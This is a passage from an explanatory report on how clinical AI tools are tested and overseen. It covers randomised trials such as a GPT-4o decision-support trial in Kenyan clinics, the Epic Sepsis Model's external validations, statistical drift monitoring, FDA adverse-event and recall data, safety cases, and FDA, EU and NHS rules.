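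In Medcalf's Imperial College London article, *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, one of the researchers says that use declined in some practices because the device added steps and fitted poorly with record systems. The article also reports nearly twice as many new cases of heart failure among patients examined with the device as among other patients, and treats this as a sign that the device performed well. This is weak evidence, because doctors chose whom to examine and would naturally have chosen patients they already suspected of having heart disease. Randomisation makes the comparison between practices fair, but it does not correct for how doctors selected patients.

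### A language model in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial of a language model during real consultations in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and provide much of Kenya's primary care, typed their notes as usual. For 52 of the 103 officers, chosen at random, OpenAI's GPT-4o processed the notes as the officers typed and returned a green, yellow or red signal with written advice. The officers could ignore both the signal and the advice. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

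The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Doctors who did not know which group a patient was in judged whether treatment had failed.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
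| Correct antibiotic decision in patients with fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The estimate for treatment failure changes direction when it is adjusted for differences between clinics and officers. The raw odds of failure were about 8% higher with AI, while the adjusted odds were an estimated 23% lower, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjusting is reasonable because randomising 103 officers left the groups unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. But a result that depends this much on the adjustment is not good evidence of a benefit, and Agweyu and colleagues say only that any benefit is probably modest.

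The trial was also too small to find a modest benefit. Its planners wanted to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which few medical interventions achieve. They also had to allow for similar results among patients of the same officer. The usual correction multiplies the number of patients required by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of patients per officer and ρ is the correlation between their results. The planners assumed a multiplier of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.006. Even that small resemblance makes 9,000 patients worth about 6,000 independent ones.

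In a sample of 2,000 visits, reviewers were more likely to rate the AI group's recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better decision-making. That may be right, but officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better decisions. Antibiotic use for fever and the treatment of high blood pressure, which depend on officers' actions, did not improve.

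The officers' response to warnings may have been part of the problem. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officers' responses unjustified in 72% of cases, which a more accurate model would not have fixed.

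The alerts gave officers written advice as well as a colour. As in MASAI, no comparison group received the same signal without the text. None of these four trials tested a model with and without explanations, so they cannot show whether explanations help patients.

### How many devices have such evidence

Evidence of this kind is scarce, although the best-known count is incomplete. Abulibdeh and colleagues linked 34 trials to the 1,357 FDA-authorised devices, but most of these trials would add little even if they succeeded. The main outcome in 28 of them was accuracy or another indirect measure, and about three-quarters of the trials enrolled no more than 500 people. Industry sponsored 32 of the trials. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

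The count almost certainly leaves out MASAI, which took place only in Sweden. Abulibdeh and colleagues' table lists no single-country trials outside the United States, though the location of one trial is unknown. Yet *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the FDA has authorised Transpara, and MASAI is registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, the registry that Abulibdeh and colleagues used. They also knew of the trial, since they cite an early MASAI paper in their introduction.

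The omission probably occurred because they relied on links in the FDA's summaries, and a summary written at the time of authorisation is unlikely to link to a trial that starts later. The search would also miss trials in other registries, such as LungIMPACT, which is registered with ISRCTN as *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023).

The figure of 34 is therefore too low, perhaps by a lot. Abulibdeh and colleagues' count of three trials with a main outcome such as death or serious illness may also be too low, but MASAI would probably not change it. By their definitions, an interval cancer rate looks more like a measure of how well screening detects cancer than of serious illness. Their main conclusion still holds, because the search would have to have missed hundreds of trials for most devices to have one.

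### Why published trials look so favourable

Published trials usually report success. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 randomised trials published between 2018 and November 2023 in which AI influenced patients' care. Seventy (81%) had a favourable main result, with the AI group doing better in 65 and not meaningfully worse in five. In one trial, an AI system working alone did significantly worse than clinicians. Earlier reviews were less positive, and McCradden, Joshi and colleagues cite a finding that two-fifths of AI tools tested in trials failed to beat standard care. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to their stricter definitions and to newer trials.

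Many of the successes were limited in scope. In 46 of the 86 trials, the main outcome was how well clinicians or the AI detected or measured something. The median trial had 359 patients, and 54 trials took place at a single centre. Thirty-seven trials concerned the digestive system, and four groups ran 24 of those. Finding more abnormalities does not always help. Han and colleagues cite a review of 21 colonoscopy trials in which AI found more polyps but not significantly more advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer.

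Publication bias could also account for much of the 81%. A company whose product fails in a trial has little reason to hurry into print, and journals may be less interested. Suppose that researchers publish 80% of favourable trials and 20% of unfavourable ones. The 70 favourable publications would then represent about 88 trials and the 16 others would represent 80, so the true success rate would be

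88 / (88 + 80) ≈ 52%.

Nobody knows what share of AI trials are published. Han and colleagues cite a review that found 627 registered trials of AI and could readily identify only nine as published. Many of the 627 were still running, so these figures don't show that researchers withheld the results of the other 618. Someone would have to follow a set of completed trials to find out how many were never published.

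LungIMPACT, TRICORDER and the Kenyan trial were far larger than the typical trial in Han and colleagues' review, and the AI tool did not improve the main outcome in any of them. Three trials are too few to establish a success rate, but they are a reason to doubt that four in five AI tools would succeed in a large trial.

### Rare harms, new versions and other hospitals

Even a large trial may be too small to detect serious harm. By the rule of three, something that happened to none of the 4,693 patients in the Kenyan AI group could still happen to about one patient in 1,560. Comparing the frequency of harms that do occur in both groups takes many more patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

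7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² patients.

Detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 patients per group. Detecting a difference between 0.4% and 0.3% in deaths and hospital admissions takes about 55,000 per group, or 110,000 in all, before any allowance for patients who share a clinician. Agweyu and colleagues also put the number at more than 100,000, and decided not to extend their trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose outcome trials of at least 2,000 patients for authorised devices. Trials of that size could detect large effects on common outcomes but would provide very little evidence about rare harms.

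A trial result is also specific to the version of the model that researchers tested. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. For interval cancers, the shares were almost the same (44.5% and 45.0%). The newer version looks slightly better, but the top score determines which women have two radiologists read their mammograms, so an update changes the screening process that MASAI tested. Language models change even faster. GPT-4o was already well behind the leading models when a journal accepted the Kenyan paper in June 2026. Repeating a trial for every update would be impractical, and "Combining the evidence: safety cases and regulation"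 covers the rules for deciding which updates need new evidence.

Results may not carry over to other places either. Much of MASAI's saving came from replacing two readings with one, and a screening service that already uses only one radiologist per mammogram has no second reading to drop. The Kenyan clinics belonged to a private urban network that regularly audits its clinicians' work, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the model might help more where care is worse. It might also help less there if clinics have fewer drugs and tests to act on its advice.

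## Watching models after deployment

Hospitals sometimes find out how well a model works only after years of using it. In 2018 Epic Systems, a major supplier of hospital record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model. It warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

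Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and got an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis developed (67%). It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of the total), and about 12% of those were correct. Only 183 of the stays with alerts, or one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, which is when a warning is most useful.

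In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Under that definition, a model can score well by picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on a definition that means little to hospitals or patients.

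Later tests mostly agreed with the Michigan result. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled results from 11 sites and found an average of 0.65. Every site scored between 0.54 and 0.72, below Epic's range. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites a wider set of outside tests that ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so the same model did well in some places and no better than chance in others. Epic's figures are not always too high. Outside tests of its Deterioration Index, which predicts intensive care transfer or death, averaged 0.79, and Epic's own tests averaged 0.80.

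Epic's first sepsis model was a logistic regression, a weighted sum that people could have read if Epic had published it. The model hospitals relied on was secret rather than opaque, but they still needed to check it as they would an opaque model, by measuring what it does on local patients.

### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, built from many decision trees. Each hospital can adjust the model to its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. In each system, the researchers looked for the alert threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

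| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites, and the new version did better at every one. But an alarm threshold chosen at one hospital could perform very differently at another. At Michigan, Emory's threshold of 37 would catch well under 60% of cases.

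The last row matters too. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all sepsis cases. An alert could have done little for patients who already had sepsis on arrival, but a hospital should not expect the model to cover them.

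In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

A hospital has to follow many patients over time to detect a small increase in a model's error rate. The checks described in "Checks that run with each prediction" cannot detect it, because each covers only a single prediction.

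| What the hospital tracks | When it is available | A change it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | A new scanner, or older patients |
| Outputs | At once | A jump in the share of patients flagged |
| True outcomes | Hours to years later | More missed cases |

A common tool is the control chart, which plots a statistic over time against limits it would rarely cross by chance alone. If a model assesses 400 patients a week and normally flags 18% of them, the weekly share flagged should stay between about 12% and 24% nearly every week. A week at 30% would need an explanation, though the cause could be an outbreak of infection rather than a fault in the model.

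Outcomes are the most informative of the three and the hardest to get. It takes at least a month to fully score a model that predicts 30-day survival. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests also measuring how well the model predicts five-day survival, since a drop in that performance would give an earlier warning.

Other labels cost money to collect. If software reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, nobody will notice its misses during routine work. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes that radiologists read a random sample of those X-rays. If the software calls 1,000 X-rays normal each month and is wrong about one of them, radiologists who read 5% would find a miss about once every 20 months.

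### How alerts change the labels

A model's own alerts can also distort the outcomes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model flags 150 patients, including 60 of those 100, and staff then prevent deterioration in 30 of the 60.

| | Without the alerts' effect | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 150 (40%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
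| Deteriorating patients whom the model flagged | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 70 (43%) |
| Unflagged patients who stay well | 810 of 850 (95%) | 810 of 850 (95%) |

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated how treatment prompted by a model's alerts distorts measurements of its performance. When alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the measured share of correct alerts was off by about 65% of its true value. A hospital that relied on those figures might retrain or abandon a model that was saving lives.

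With sepsis, alerts can instead make a model look more accurate than it is. The definition in the 2026 study requires organ damage, a culture order and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and the drugs, and the patient then counts as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the overall sepsis rate did not change when the new version was introduced. That is reassuring, but the same rate could include different patients. The new version sent alerts while the old one ran silently, so any such bias would exaggerate the improvement.

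Hiding the output for randomly chosen patients would avoid both distortions, but it raises the ethical problem discussed in "Silent trials". Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and add them back. In the example, adding back the 30 prevented cases brings the total to 100. The model missed 40 of these, which gives the true sensitivity of 60%.

The correction worked well in simulations. In practice it needs a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, which can be hard to get because doctors treat sicker patients more often, for reasons the records may not contain. It also assumes one prediction per patient, so it would not yet fit a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

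### Drift without harm, and harm without visible drift

Drift is a change over time in a deployed model's inputs or performance. Researchers distinguish three kinds of change in the data:

- Covariate shift: the inputs change, but a given input still means the same thing. A clinic starts seeing younger patients.
- Label shift: the condition becomes more or less common, but looks the same in those who have it. Flu season arrives.
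- Concept drift: the same input comes to mean something different. A new treatment halves the risk for patients whose records look just as they did before.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a large natural shift, the arrival of COVID-19. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after the pandemic began at three hospital sites in Mississauga, Canada, and a network that detects 14 findings. A statistical test on the images and the network's outputs detected the first wave, with some delay. The network's average AUROC hardly changed, so monitoring that average alone would have missed the shift.

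The researchers then created artificial shifts by changing the mix of patients. With 4,000 X-rays in each group, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in those over 65 only at 30%. Detecting a rise in the share of men required 4,000 X-rays and a 40% increase, and with 500 X-rays the test never gave a significant result. A small hospital could take months to collect 4,000. Averaging also hid some changes, since scores for individual diseases moved more than the overall score.

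An alarm about the inputs may have no bearing on the model's answers. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed this with two chest X-ray networks. They altered the networks' internal values only in directions that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. A monitor of the internal values still raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. When they changed the images themselves, for example by blurring or darkening them, the internal-value monitor raised an alarm for 97% of the changes and the output monitor for 52%.

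Neither monitor measured harm reliably. A shift in the average predicted probability was the best guide to whether the probabilities had become less accurate, but the internal values were a better guide to a fall in AUROC. Both networks scored below the researchers' own minimum on the unaltered images, so the exact rates may not apply to a good clinical product.

Concept drift is more dangerous because inputs and outputs can both look normal. If a new treatment halves the risk of death and the model has no data on who receives it, the model will keep predicting the old risk for treated patients, which is now twice their actual risk. Checking inputs won't reveal the error. EuroSCORE failed in a similar way, increasingly overestimating deaths after heart surgery. Input monitoring is still useful as an inexpensive signal that it is time to collect labels, but a hospital that collects them only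 after such a signal will miss this kind of failure.

### Tests with stated error rates

Radiology departments often rely on informal feedback and occasional audits to monitor AI models, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026). In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) want hospitals to replace these methods with statistical tests whose rates of false alarms and missed changes are known in advance.

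They propose two stages. The first compares data from before and after deployment and asks whether the distribution has changed. If it has, the second asks whether performance has dropped by more than an amount τ that the hospital has chosen as clinically important:

*M*(before) − *M*(after) > τ,

where *M* could be accuracy or sensitivity. If so, the hospital looks for the patients most affected, collects more labels for them and recalibrates the model.

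Testing separately for shifts in the data and drops in performance is sensible, since COVID-19 changed the X-rays in Mississauga without lowering the average score. Testing performance only after detecting a shift is riskier. Kore and colleagues' test could not detect even large shifts with 500 images, and if a shift were missed, nobody would check performance. Dolin and colleagues include a test for concept drift, but that test needs labels too.

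Monitoring a model can require many labels. Suppose a model's sensitivity was 90% and a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The hospital needs about 250 patients who have the condition. If 2% of patients have it, the hospital must confirm outcomes for about 12,600 people. Dolin and colleagues call the shortage of labels the main unsolved problem.

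### Why a weekly 5% test raises false alarms

An ordinary 5% test gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing is wrong. That is tolerable for a single test, but monitoring repeats it. If a hospital tests each week's new patients for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice. Testing each algorithm once a week, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, would produce about 44 false alarms a year.

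When a hospital pools all the data so far and retests it every week, false alarms build up more slowly because each test shares most of its data with the last. But a false alarm is still certain if the hospital keeps testing for long enough. Dividing the 5% among 52 tests, with a limit of about 0.1% for each, keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5%. However, this makes real changes harder to detect, and the hospital has to start again when the year is up.

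Sequential tests allow for repeated looks from the start. Suppose a hospital accepts an error rate of 10% and wants to know if it rises to 20%. It starts with a score of 1 and updates the score after each patient whose outcome it has confirmed:

- If the model was wrong, multiply by 0.20/0.10 = 2.
- If the model was right, multiply by 0.80/0.90 ≈ 0.89.

When the error rate is 10%, each patient multiplies the score by an average of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1, so the score has no tendency to rise. A theorem about fair games then limits the chance that it will ever reach 20 to 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore check the score after every patient indefinitely, sound the alarm at 20, and keep the total risk of a false alarm to at most 5%. If the error rate is 20% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 75 patients on average.

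This version reacts more slowly after a long good record. After 1,000 patients at a 10% error rate, the score is typically so close to zero that if the error rate rose to 20%, it would take about 900 more patients to trigger the alarm. CUSUM, a related method, solves this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. But CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, so the hospital sets the threshold according to the average gap it wants between false alarms.

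Hospitals usually monitor several measures for several patient groups, and each monitor adds false alarms. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control the share of false alarms across many simultaneous monitors. But none of these methods corrects biased labels. If alerts prevent the outcomes they predict, a sequential test will count those successes as errors and may correctly detect a rise in the recorded error rate.

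### Adverse events and recalls

US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE for reports on 691 AI devices. They found 489 events involving 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Manufacturers had recalled 40 of the 691 devices, 113 times in all.

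These figures are a poor measure of how often the devices' predictions were wrong. One device accounted for 27 recalls. Three-quarters of the recalls concerned software, but typical faults included flipped images, lost scans and incorrect doses. Other recalls involved a low battery and a scanner loud enough to damage hearing. One program was recalled for low sensitivity, which had delayed diagnoses, but such cases are rare.

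*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains why a system that collects reports of single cases can miss a model's errors. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease and the patient turns out not to have it, that is not a malfunction, because one in five such patients should not have the disease. If the model gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, but nobody can see this in any single case. A doctor who finds a tool useless may also ignore it without reporting anything. Nearly all of the 1,709 sepsis cases missed at Michigan would have looked to the staff like ordinary cases in which no alert sounded.

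The reports that do arrive are hard to use. Babic and colleagues linked 943 of them to 823 AI devices, and fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. Every report lacked the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether a health professional had filed it. The reporters said both deaths in the data were unrelated to the device. One event classed as an injury followed a false negative that the manufacturer traced to a human analyst. The database doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can turn the counts into rates.

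Recalls also give only a partial picture. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that makers had recalled 43 of 903 devices, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found neither a MAUDE report nor a European safety notice. Makers had recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only products. Software-only products may be safer, since they have no battery or moving parts, but their errors are also easier to overlook. Recall data cannot show how much each explains the lower rate.

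Studies planned in advance would fill much of this gap, but few makers describe any. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which about 9% of the documents for FDA-registered AI devices described a prospective post-market study. The closest later figure comes from Abulibdeh and colleagues, who report linked trials for 34 of 1,357 devices. That count includes trials of any kind, so it can't be used to judge whether monitoring has become more common. Some makers may monitor their products without mentioning it in public documents, but a hospital choosing between two products would have no way to know which makers do.

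## Combining the evidence: safety cases and regulation

A hospital deciding whether to use a model may have a held-out score, stress tests, a silent trial and a monitoring plan. Someone has to judge whether together these justify using the model on patients. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It sets out the judgement so that other people can check it.

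A safety case breaks a top claim into sub-claims small enough to support with evidence, and it states its assumptions. For example, the top claim might be that a hospital can safely use a model to move suspected pneumonias to the front of its X-ray queue.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags at least 90% of pneumonias here | Silent trial on local X-rays | The recorded diagnoses are right |
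| Its answer does not depend on the scanner or the hospital's tag | Stress tests that alter these features | The tests cover the shortcuts the model might use |
| Radiologists still find the pneumonias it misses | Trial with staff | They stay as careful after months of use |
| The hospital will notice if the model gets worse | Monthly check of confirmed cases | There are enough cases to reveal a change |

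If the top claim depends on all four sub-claims and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. More evidence for the first sub-claim, such as a larger silent trial, would not reduce the doubt about the other three.

### The AMLAS method

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a way to build such a case while developing a model. The method comes from the University of York and has six stages:

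1. Scoping: decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the model must meet.
2. Requirements: turn these into something measurable. For cancer screening, this could mean acceptable rates of true and false positives, allowing for how closely a clinician checks the output.
3. Data: specify, collect and check the data.
4. Learning: build the model and test it during development.
5. Verification: check the finished model against the requirements.
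6. Deployment: install the model in the wider system and test them together.

Each stage has a template for its part of the argument, and a failure at one stage can send the developers back to an earlier one. The work can be extensive. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a car's pedestrian-braking system, reports that AMLAS produces 34 documents and other items of evidence.

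The top claim in an AMLAS safety case is only that the model meets the safety requirements assigned to it in a defined setting. The case states as an assumption that those requirements are the right ones, and the safety case for the whole system has to defend that assumption. A sepsis alarm could therefore meet every requirement in its AMLAS case and still be unsafe because nobody considered how often nurses would ignore it.

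### The AI Clinician

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis in intensive care. The model learned from records of doctors' decisions by reinforcement learning, a method that favours actions expected to earn the most reward. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days.

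Experts disagree on the right doses for sepsis, so the researchers defined four decisions that looked clearly wrong. They counted how often doctors made them in 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. Blood pressure here is mean arterial pressure in mmHg.

| | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition arose | Doctors made the decision |
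|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| B | Pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C | Pressure of 55 or less, with signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| D | Pressure of 75 or more, with signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous recommendations than the doctors for A, B and D, but the difference for C was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, a value chosen by trial and error.

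| | Hazardous decisions | Share of all decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

Festor and colleagues emphasise that the retrained model made 12% fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors. But the retraining removed only 1,150 of the original model's 20,079 hazardous decisions, or about 6%. It used a penalty, which discourages such decisions but doesn't prevent them. Explicit limits define all four hazards, so a simple runtime monitor could have caught the other 18,929 recommendations and referred them to a doctor.

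The doctors' total is also doubtful. The counts for the four hazards add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Some decisions may count under two hazards, but such a round difference looks like a mistake. With the higher total, the reduction would be about 16%.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers measured these rates on the records they had used for training, so the results aren't even a held-out test. The comparison with doctors is also uncertain because some of the doctors' "hazardous" decisions may have been sensible. The researchers trained separate models to predict these decisions and used SHAP to see which features mattered. They found that doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill. The data probably also included some dying patients whose doctors had deliberately stopped treatment. *Artificial intelligence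 in health care*, which discusses the same model, notes growing evidence that no single blood pressure target suits every patient with sepsis.

Festor and colleagues conclude that the retraining improved safety without substantially harming performance. They base this on each policy's estimated reward, which was 99.5 for the original model, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. Some drop was expected because the new reward includes penalties. But these rewards were estimated from old records for doses that nobody gave, so they are not evidence that more patients would survive.

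The study therefore supports one modest sub-claim, that on its training records the model recommends four dangerous doses somewhat less often than doctors gave them. The project did not include AMLAS's data and deployment stages, and the researchers describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators differ in whether they ask for an explanation, for prospective evidence (results from patients whom researchers follow forward in time) or for monitoring.

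| Rules | Explanation | Prospective evidence | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | A description of the model's design | No general requirement | Yes |
| FDA guidance on change plans | No | No general requirement | Yes, to show when a change is needed |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Yes, the basis for recommendations | No, but makers should describe their validation studies | No |
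| EU AI Act | Enough information to interpret outputs | No general requirement | Yes |
| NHS standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 | No | No | Yes, of known and new hazards |

FDA guidance is not binding, and makers can satisfy the law in other ways. The broadest of the three FDA documents, on AI-enabled device software, has been a draft since January 2025. The FDA intends it to cover what makers submit for authorisation and how they manage a device throughout its life. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* reports that the draft encourages makers to be open about a model's design, validate it across representative populations and monitor it for drift. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the draft is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

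Rules for generative AI devices are at an earlier stage. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August asking how to assess and monitor them, and Taylor reports that draft guidance is also a priority for 2027.

### Agreeing to changes in advance

A maker that updates an authorised model may need the FDA's permission again. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it can instead ask the agency to approve a plan for future changes. Kelly describes three parts of the plan: a list of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The protocol sets the measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance, and the maker should not release a version that fails. It can also list triggers for an update, such as drift in the data.

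For example, a plan could let the maker of a chest X-ray model retrain it for a new scanner. Extending the model from adults to children could require a new submission, because changes made under the plan must stay within the authorised use.

A fixed pass mark is less protective if the maker can keep trying. Suppose a maker trains 20 new versions, all slightly too inaccurate, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

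1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data for the final version. It should also repeat the stress tests, because D'Amour and colleagues found that models with nearly equal scores can behave differently. Even a good plan determines only whether an update needs new permission, not whether an earlier trial's benefit to patients still applies to the new version.

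### When an explanation exempts software from FDA oversight

Since 2016, US law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It uses ordinary medical information, such as symptoms or individual test results.
- It offers recommendations to health professionals without replacing their judgement.
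- It lets them review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The last condition is the closest the FDA comes to requiring an explanation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), finalized in January, interprets this condition. The full text, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), recommends a plain-language account of the general method, the data and the validation results. It also recommends that the software point out problems with the patient's data, such as missing values. The FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient. However, it lists AI techniques among the acceptable general methods, so an opaque model might qualify with a good account of its evidence.

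Whether the FDA applies its device rules also depends on how much time the clinician has. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) gives the example of software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for this software. The rules would apply if it predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours, because the clinician would have too little time to review the basis for the prediction. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis is also a device.

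The exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will use their own judgement. The experiments with clinicians give reason to doubt this because some physicians using CORA gave up correct answers even after reading its sources. An explanation can therefore help exempt software from FDA oversight without protecting patients from its mistakes.

### European and British rules

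The EU's AI Act classes many AI medical devices as high-risk. Kelly lists the main duties for their makers:

- manage risks throughout the device's life (Article 9)
- use relevant and representative data (Article 10)
- give users the information they need to interpret outputs (Article 13)
- test and declare the device's accuracy (Article 15)
- monitor its performance after sale (Article 72)

Article 13 does not seem to require a reason for each prediction. The Act's original timetable applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest, so they do not apply in December 2026 under either timetable.

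England's National Health Service has long required safety cases for health software. Standard DCB0129 applies to the makers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. Both must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case. Having both do this is useful because a maker cannot know every hospital's equipment and routines. But the standards cover health software in general and set no special test for opaque models, so the quality of the evidence depends heavily on the people who write and review the case.

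### A checklist in which the weakest part decides

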